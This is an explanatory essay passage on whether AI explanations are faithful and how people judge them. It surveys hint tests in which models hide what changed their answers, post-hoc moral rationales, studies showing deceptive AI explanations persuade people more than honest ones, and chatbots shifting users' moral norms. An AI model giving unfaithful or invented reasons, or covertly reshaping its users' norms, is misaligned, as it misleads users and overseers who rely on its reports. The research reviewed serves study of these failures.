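- **Numbers:** the third displayed the agent's estimate of how good each possible action was. The agent always chose the action with the highest estimate, but the researchers did not label the numbers or say what they meant.

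The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no background in AI. Both groups ranked the robot that gave rationales highest overall. The students found the robot that stated its actions easier to understand than the one that gave numbers, but ranked the latter as more intelligent. Several thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, though they didn't know what the numbers meant.

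People without an AI background ranked the robot that gave numbers below the one that stated its actions on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

The numbers were the most faithful of the three explanations, because they determined every move. But they showed only which action had the highest estimate, not why the agent valued it. A faithful explanation can therefore give most people little information, and they may still credit the agent for it. If the purchasing agent reported that the £160 printer had a "supplier score of 0.87", the manager might take this as a sign of careful calculation without knowing what the score measured.

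The two groups probably differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was students at a single university and the other was online workers. This makes the comparison between them less certain, but both groups showed misplaced faith in numbers.

### What a faithfulness test can check

People who rate an explanation usually see only the explanation and the action. They can judge whether the reason makes sense, but many processes could have produced the same action and explanation.

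In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), researchers trained language models to give explanations that were more consistent with how the models had reached their answers. To check that the training hadn't made the explanations harder to read, three graduate students rated their plausibility, which averaged 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. The paper notes that faithfulness depends on signals inside the model that human raters cannot see, so ratings like these could stay the same even if a model became much more or less faithful.

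To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies, because even a careful reading of the explanation can't show whether it is faithful. Suppose the purchasing agent says it rejected the £120 printer because the seller was not approved. A tester could add the seller to the approved list and run the purchase again. If the agent still rejected the printer, the seller's status was not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one.

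*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses this approach on language models. It measures which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the same concepts.

Such tests can also mislead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing methods suit language models poorly, partly because edits as small as removing a comma can change a model's answer. Asking the model for an explanation can also change its answer. A tester who edits the approved list would therefore need to repeat the purchase with several wordings before concluding that the seller's status changed the result.

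### Reasons before and after a moral choice

A language model can give its reasons before or after it makes a choice. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The models had to decide which of two individuals or groups to save.

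Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight concerned consequences, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most to contribute. The other eight concerned rules and duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. On average, the share of consequence-based reasons exceeded the share of rule-based ones by 0.052 when the models reasoned before choosing and by 0.230 when they explained afterwards. Consequences therefore made up about 53% of the reasons before a choice and about 62% after it.

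Samway and colleagues found that models gave reasons based on consequences more often when explaining a choice they had already made than when reasoning before it. This finding is better supported than their description of the reasoning before a choice as favouring rules. That reasoning did favour rules in dilemmas about gender, but on average across all the dilemmas it was almost evenly split between rules and consequences.

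When the models decided first, they talked more about consequences but saved the larger group less often. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they averaged 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. For example, a model might save one doctor instead of five criminals, then cite what the doctor could contribute to society. The researchers suggest that models that decide first may follow associations from their training data, such as between doctors and social worth, and then construct a justification.

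This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because changing the order changed the decisions as well as the reasons, so the two sets of reasons partly concern different choices. However, the reasons models gave after deciding were also less closely related to how often they saved the larger group, as one would expect if those reasons had less to do with the decision.

When a manager asks an agent why it made a purchase, the agent may give a different kind of reason from the one it would have given beforehand. A reason recorded before the purchase would be better evidence of why the agent made it, but even that may not be the real reason.

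### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Many current language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers often test whether this text is faithful by giving the model a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example by saying that a professor thinks it is correct.
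3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When models switched their answers after seeing a hint, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier test by other researchers, which Young followed, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was 53.9% across Young's 12 models when the hint invited the model to agree with someone's opinion.

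The difference between the reasoning and the final answer matters more for users. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn that a hint had changed it. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. The keyword search probably counted some passing mentions of the hint, because 87.5% is close to the highest rate that any model reached under the stricter method.

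Researchers disagree about what it means when a model doesn't acknowledge a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it. That argument would then be part of why the model chose the option, even if the model didn't mention the opinion. The results of hint tests also depend on how the answers are marked. When Young marked the same answers using three methods, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

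### Using an explanation to predict the next case

Hint tests are also limited because they work only if the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. The test is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

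In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then reads about a patient who differs in one or two ways, such as age, and predicts the model's answer for that patient. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ the accuracy with them, the score is:

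(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations achieve. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations have provided 6 of the 20 percentage points available, so the score is 0.30. A score of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means they mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five other language models as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations of the same answers by models from other families. If the explanations had merely sounded plausible, it shouldn't have mattered which model wrote them. The advantage was small (1.7 to 4.3 percentage points) but appeared in all five model families.

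However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although the rule it had cited required it to continue in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Newer models have since replaced both, but someone who read only the first answer from any model could not detect this kind of inconsistency.

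Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 0.06, compared with 0.43 for predicting diabetes. This is especially a problem for justifications, which often cite moral rules and values. Scores also vary a lot, so a good average across thousands of cases doesn't mean that a particular explanation is reliable.

Because the observers were language models, the test doesn't show whether people would benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included human participants and found that explanations made them more confident and their predictions more accurate. This confidence is welcome when an explanation is faithful, but it could make people less able to question a misleading one.

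### Can readers tell which reasons mattered?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell from the text which steps of a model's reasoning mattered. In the study, 80 graduates read the reasoning that two models had produced for simple maths problems. Each of the 50 questions showed them a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Removing one of the four had caused the model to write something different in place of the target sentence, while removing any of the others had made no real difference. Participants had to pick the one that mattered.

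Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

One of the problems is about James, who runs 60-metre sprints. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing it made no difference, probably because the model could still find the distance in the problem.

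The experiment tested whether readers understood how one sentence leads to another, which isn't the same as understanding why the model reached its answer. Removing "let me break this down" may have changed only the order in which the model set out the facts, so readers could fail this test and still understand the overall solution. They did somewhat better with one model than the other (38% compared with 21%), so some reasoning texts may be easier to follow. Still, the results are a reason to doubt anyone's impression of which step in a text was decisive.

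People become suspicious when a reason is implausible, as they did of the robot that claimed to have leftover cookies, but a false reason that sounds plausible doesn't alert them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied false explanations with 1,192 people in the United States. Each person rated how likely 20 news headlines or trivia statements were to be true. After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, with or without an explanation, and the person could revise the rating. The researchers used GPT-3 to write honest and deceptive explanations, then kept the best ones.

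Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than an incorrect verdict without an explanation did. Trusting AI less, or doing better on a test of reflective thinking, did not reliably protect people. People were less convinced when the explanation's reasons did not support its conclusion. Readers can notice a gap in the logic from the text alone, but they have to already know the truth or look it up to spot a false fact.

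At least one trivia item appears to be mislabelled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and treats as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so people were right to believe this explanation. If other items have similar errors, the trivia results overstate how persuasive deceptive explanations are. A separate group of participants rated the headlines, so errors in the trivia wouldn't affect those results.

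The false explanations were also about the world, not about the AI system. The experiment therefore suggests that a false repair forecast could persuade the manager more than a recommendation with no explanation would. It doesn't test whether the manager would believe a false account of why the agent chose the printer. A false account of this kind could be even harder to detect, because the manager can look up repair rates but can't observe how the agent decided.

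### Which goal is the agent pursuing?

Even when an explanation contains accurate information about an agent, people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They then gave 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each type of explanation helped them understand the goal:

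| What participants saw | Correct answers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would identify the agent's goal 25% of the time. People rated the sentence about the agent's next action almost as helpful as the video, but it helped them identify the goal only slightly more often than chance. They were "very confident" in 48 of their answers about these sentences, and only about 21% of those were correct. People rated the description of rewards lowest, but their accuracy with it was the second-highest. Much of that accuracy came from one goal, losing a life, because only the agent with that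 goal expected negative rewards.

When people saw the highlighted images, their most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. The clearest case was the agent trying to lose a life. In 37 of 100 answers, people said it was trying to eat dots. Accuracy across all four goals was only slightly below chance, so the images may have been more uninformative than misleading overall, but people's mistakes did follow a pattern.

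Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal may differ from those the agent's neural network uses. An image can highlight a ghost because the agent is chasing it, avoiding it or trying to run into it. A viewer has to guess the reason and may choose the goal a human player would normally have. Similarly, when participants read only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct equally often. They may have found it hard to believe that an agent would try to lose a life.

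Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have improved their scores. The agents also sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognize. Neither problem would explain why people felt they understood some explanations that had barely helped them.

### Feeling able to predict a system

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, July 2026) introduced a questionnaire that measures how well people feel they can predict a system. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with how well 200 people actually predicted a simple program.

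The program labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It makes systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 labelled reviews, predicted the labels of new ones and then filled in the questionnaire. Some also saw how much each word had counted, as coloured highlighting or a bar chart. Both displays were faithful, because the program used only the word scores.

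People who saw the highlighting felt the program was more predictable than people who saw the bar charts, even though the two displays contained the same information. But the type of explanation had no detectable effect on how many labels people predicted correctly. Other participants, who saw word scores with random variation added, made fewer correct predictions but felt the program was just as predictable. Across all participants, the correlation between predictability ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05.

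In a more detailed analysis that accounted for trust and other factors, people who said they felt more able to predict the program made slightly more correct predictions, but higher trust went with fewer correct predictions. Most of the eight groups differed in the explanation they saw, and each had only 25 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of explanations on accuracy. The explanations were faithful by design, so any failure to improve people's predictions cannot be due to false explanations.

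Other research on liking and performance helps to explain this. Schuff and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted a decision aid that led them to worse results. They also cite a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. The active classes took more effort, which the students seem to have mistaken for poor learning. Similarly, people may poorly rate an explanation that makes them think, even if it teaches them more about an agent than an easier one would.

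Before the purchasing agent orders the chairs, the office manager could use its explanation of the printer purchase to write down which chair they think it will choose, then compare this with its choice. One correct prediction could be luck, but several in a row would be better evidence of understanding than the manager's feeling of having understood. If the predictions were often wrong, the manager would know not to rely on that feeling, but would still need to find out whether the explanation was false or they had misread it.

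## Should human expectations be the standard?

Suppose the purchasing agent truthfully reports why it bought the £160 printer, and the manager understands the reason well enough to predict which chairs the agent will choose, but still rejects the reason. If human expectations are the standard, the agent's justification has failed. A critic could answer that the manager is wrong and that someone better qualified should judge.

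### The argument for the standard

The case for using people's expectations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever makes a decision owes reasons to the people it affects.
2. Those people can assess a reason only against norms that they hold or could accept.
3. So a justification that fails by those norms fails.

The argument is about normative expectations, so what people predict has no weight in it.

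Kolářová and Schmude support the first premise by pointing to the power that decision-makers hold over people. A public agency can refuse someone a benefit, and that person needs the agency's reasons to decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it, and whether to go to court. They also cite Vredenburgh's point that even when humans decide, people rarely care about the exact thought process behind a choice. People want to know whether someone can defend it by norms, values and legitimate goals. The premise is less convincing when applied to everyone a decision affects. The seller of the £120 printer lost an order, but a company doesn't normally owe an explanation to every seller it doesn't buy from. The manager has a stronger claim to one because the manager gave the agent its instructions.

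The second premise conflates the norms people hold with the norms they could accept. Researchers can use surveys to measure the norms people hold. The idea of norms they could accept comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) makes justifiability to others the test of right and wrong. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. His test depends on whether people have good grounds to object, whether or not they actually do. If a manager rejected the approved-seller defence only because a friend owns the unapproved shop, a survey would count the manager's low rating, but Scanlon's test would not.

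The conclusion depends on how we interpret "norms." If they are the norms people hold, a failed justification doesn't justify the purchase *to this manager*, but the purchase may still have been right. If they are norms people could accept, the failure is more serious, but we can't establish it with a rating scale. On either interpretation, the argument explains only how a justification can fail, and doesn't show that one succeeds whenever people accept it.

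Actual objections still matter because they can reveal problems that nobody else has noticed. Kolářová and Schmude give the example of an organization that claims its algorithm is neutral about race, but makes a decision that looks racially biased to the person who receives it. They argue that this person should be able to trigger a review. The objection gives the organization a reason to check the algorithm, even though it doesn't prove that the algorithm is biased.

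However, Kolářová and Schmude don't want the people affected to do all the checking. Individual complaints can't fix a fault that runs through a whole system, and people who have to check every decision may give up. They compare this to cookie notices, which ask people to protect their own privacy so often that many stop trying.

### Bias, disagreement and deception

One objection to using human expectations as the standard is that people's judgments are biased. If people rate a sound forecast lower because the printer later broke, an agent that learned from their ratings would favour purchases that are easy to defend after bad luck, even when others were better on average.

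People's own norms can correct some of these biases. When someone says that outcomes shouldn't count but gives ratings that show outcome bias, a designer could follow the stated norm and ignore the ratings that conflict with it. But this works only if people reject the bias on reflection, and many people think outcomes should count. It also fails when someone, after careful thought, still doesn't want to buy from sellers of a certain nationality. Scanlon's test can deal with this case, because those sellers could reasonably reject a principle that allowed buyers to exclude them for their nationality, but the standard then depends on other people as well as the agent's user.

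People also disagree with each other, as the drivers did about when a car should signal. One reply is that people who had a say in the norms behind a decision can accept it even if they would have decided differently. Kolářová and Schmude describe a system for distributing donated food, which Lee and colleagues designed with a local community in 2019. The people affected chose how much weight to give to factors such as income, access to food and travel time. Their involvement made them more willing to accept the system's decisions, including ones that sent a donation to someone else.

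That approach suits a community that shares a resource and can compromise over weights. It helps less when one side finds the other's norm abhorrent. Scanlon compares individual objections instead of counting votes. Suppose the extra £40 comes out of a fund that 40 employees share, so each loses £1, but the cheaper printer could give one of them an electric shock. The 39 others can't outvote that person, because none of them has an objection nearly as strong. This settles easy cases, but people may still disagree about whose objection is stronger.

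Another objection is that false accounts can satisfy people, so an agent could meet the standard by inventing better reasons. The natural reply is that people also hold a norm against deception. A manager who accepted the repair forecast would stop accepting it on learning that the agent had made it up, so the justification never met the manager's norms.

Human expectations are not enough as a standard, because people's approval means little until someone has checked the facts. Kolářová and Schmude cite a framework that makes checking easier, in which an organization states the goals and norms behind a decision and supplies a record that shows whether it kept to them. The purchasing agent could likewise cite the approved-seller policy and attach a log of which sellers it had checked, and when, so that the manager could judge the policy and an auditor could check the log.

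### When the agent changes the user's norms

The hardest objection is that an agent can change the norms by which people judge it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a language model can change these norms. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another from utilitarian principles.

To measure people's moral leanings, they used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm would produce a better overall result, so a rule against harm and a concern for consequences point in different directions. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little to be worth it, and both point towards rejecting it. The method assumes that a person follows consequences with probability U. When they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability D. The chance that they reject the harm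 is then:

- **When the two agree:** U + (1 − U)D
- **When the two conflict:** (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives U, and D follows from it. For example, someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the two agree, and six of the ten where they conflict, has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Separate scores make it possible to measure whether a person has become more utilitarian without becoming less attached to rules.

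In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and then gave their own answer. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. The rule-based model increased people's rule-based leaning and left their utilitarian leaning about the same, while the utilitarian model did the reverse. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

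These are large effects for about 50 exchanges per person. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalized the arguments. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. New dilemmas at the end would have better tested whether participants' norms had changed.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that answered without a chatbot. After the dilemmas, it asked about 11 proposed policies that the models had never discussed. Each model again moved people towards its own principles. Among people who had talked to the rule-based model, the stronger rule-based leaning was associated with less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect.

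This wasn't a shift to the political left or right, since the policies included abortion freedom, firearm restrictions, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that people who leaned more towards rule-based morality would be warier of endorsing any change, because supporting a new policy feels like a more active choice than keeping an old one. The evidence is weaker than for the dilemmas, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not the moral leaning they think explains people's views on policy.

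If a purchasing agent has the same kind of influence, the manager's approval could rise even if the agent's purchases did not improve. An agent that justified every order by saying the product was reliable might gradually persuade the manager that reliability matters more than price. By the end of the year, the manager might approve purchases that would have seemed wasteful in January.

A defender of the standard can reply that people often change their norms through conversation, and that some of these changes are improvements. The manager may have been wrong about reliability. Scanlon's condition that agreement be informed and unforced offers a way to separate learning from manipulation. Under this condition, the manager should have been able to examine the agent's arguments, hear the other side and disagree. Lyu and colleagues' models each argued for only one side, which meets this condition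 poorly. Lyu and colleagues warn of covert "moral engineering" and ask who should decide which principles a model promotes.

A company could guard against this by recording the manager's priorities before the agent starts work. It could also ask people who have never used the agent to judge some of its purchases, much as the second experiment used people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. If the manager's view had moved far from either, someone should find out why. But the company shouldn't hold the agent to the January priorities forever, because then the manager couldn't learn anything from it.

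### Do people ask too much of machines?

Human expectations may also be unfair to machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. They review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. A colleague who bought the £160 printer might also give the manager a sincere explanation that had little to do with the real cause.

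Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision, yet people worry more about algorithms. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

If so, part of the demand for explanations from machines comes from a factual mistake. Better-informed people might drop that part, or they might keep it and start asking more of judges and doctors. Showing that people apply two standards doesn't settle which one is wrong.

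Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and identify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are also practical reasons for a double standard. A human buyer with an irrational dislike of one brand affects a single office, while the same fault in a purchasing agent could affect every company that uses the agent. A higher standard can also be easier to apply to an agent, because a tester can repeat its purchase a hundred times with one fact changed but can't do that with a colleague's decision.

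This dispute is about explanations and applies less to justifications. If Vredenburgh is right, people want both humans and machines to have a defence based on legitimate norms. The manager can therefore hold a human buyer and an AI agent to the same norm about sellers and still ask the agent for more evidence that it followed it.

### Expert rubrics and informed expectations

If ordinary reactions are unreliable, experts could set the standard. *MoReBench* (2025) is a test of moral reasoning based on this idea. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a language model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

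Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Some cover whether the model identifies a relevant consideration, and others whether it explains how considerations interact or avoids harmful advice. A second expert reviewed each set. Another language model grades the reasoning against the criteria.

This method doesn't require experts to agree on what to do. To test this, the researchers had two groups of experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. People on either side of a dilemma can apparently do equally well by the same criteria, which partly answers the objection that people disagree about what to do.

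But good human reasoning scored well below perfect, so the criteria may be too demanding. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many are too specific. Under the test's instructions, experts should write criteria that most good answers would meet and that don't depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the 11,450 criteria they examined broke this rule. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

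Language models decided which criteria were too specific and rewrote them, so models helped shape a test that models take. The new criteria may also be too easy, because the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on them, close to the 90.2 of the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The true quality of the models' reasoning may lie between the two sets of scores. The 18-point change from rewording shows how much an expert standard depends on its wording.

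Expert criteria also come from a particular group of people. About 83% of these experts were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A separate part of *MoReBench* tests whether models can reason within five moral theories, including Scanlon's, and models favoured some theories, such as utilitarianism, over others. A model could do well on the Scanlon questions without finding out what anyone affected by a decision would object to.

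A designer could instead keep ordinary people as judges but give them more information. Before rating the printer purchase, the manager would see the seller's history, the repair rates and the best argument for the cheaper model. This would remove objections that rest on missing facts, such as one that assumes the cheap seller is honest. However, if the agent chooses the information, informing the manager could become another way of changing the manager's norms, so someone else should make the case against the purchase.

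None of these methods can establish that the agent's stated reason was its real one. That takes a separate test of truth. Each method would let through a different kind of bad defence:

| Standard | A bad defence that could pass |
|---|---|
| People's immediate reactions | An invented repair forecast |
| Informed expectations | A one-sided case that leaves out the critics' best evidence |
| Expert criteria | A thorough list of considerations that played no part in the choice |
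| A test of truth | An honest admission that the agent favours sellers who pay its developer |

A test of whether a reason is true doesn't show whether it is good, so it can't replace human expectations. It works best alongside informed judgments, with expert criteria used to check for considerations everyone else has missed.

### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't make their expectations the standard for a good one. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right under the EU's AI Act when:

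- an organization makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system from a list in the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential services;
- the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree; and
- they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organization must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. EU or national law can also make exceptions.

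An ordinary printer purchase would fall outside Article 86, but a job rejection could fall within it. A rejected applicant might learn that an AI system had ranked the applications and that a gap in their work history had counted against them. The article doesn't explicitly require the employer to defend counting such gaps. The applicant's right to an explanation depends partly on their own view of the harm, but the article doesn't make their norms the standard for judging the explanation.

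*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues for a demanding interpretation of Article 86, in which explanations must be detailed enough for people to recognize a breach of their rights and complain to a regulator. BEUC bases this partly on the EU Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which concerned a customer whom an algorithm had judged too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The court held that data protection law required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and BEUC argues that the same reasoning applies to Article 86. BEUC also wants organizations to offer explanations without being asked.

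The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act's regime for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not postponed. But the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk were postponed, and apply only from 2 December 2027.

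The right therefore appears to be in force already, but it depends on a high-risk classification that is not yet in force. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to a list that is already in the Act. Enforcement is also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had still not appointed the authorities that would supervise these systems. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant may do better to rely on data protection law, if it covers the decision.
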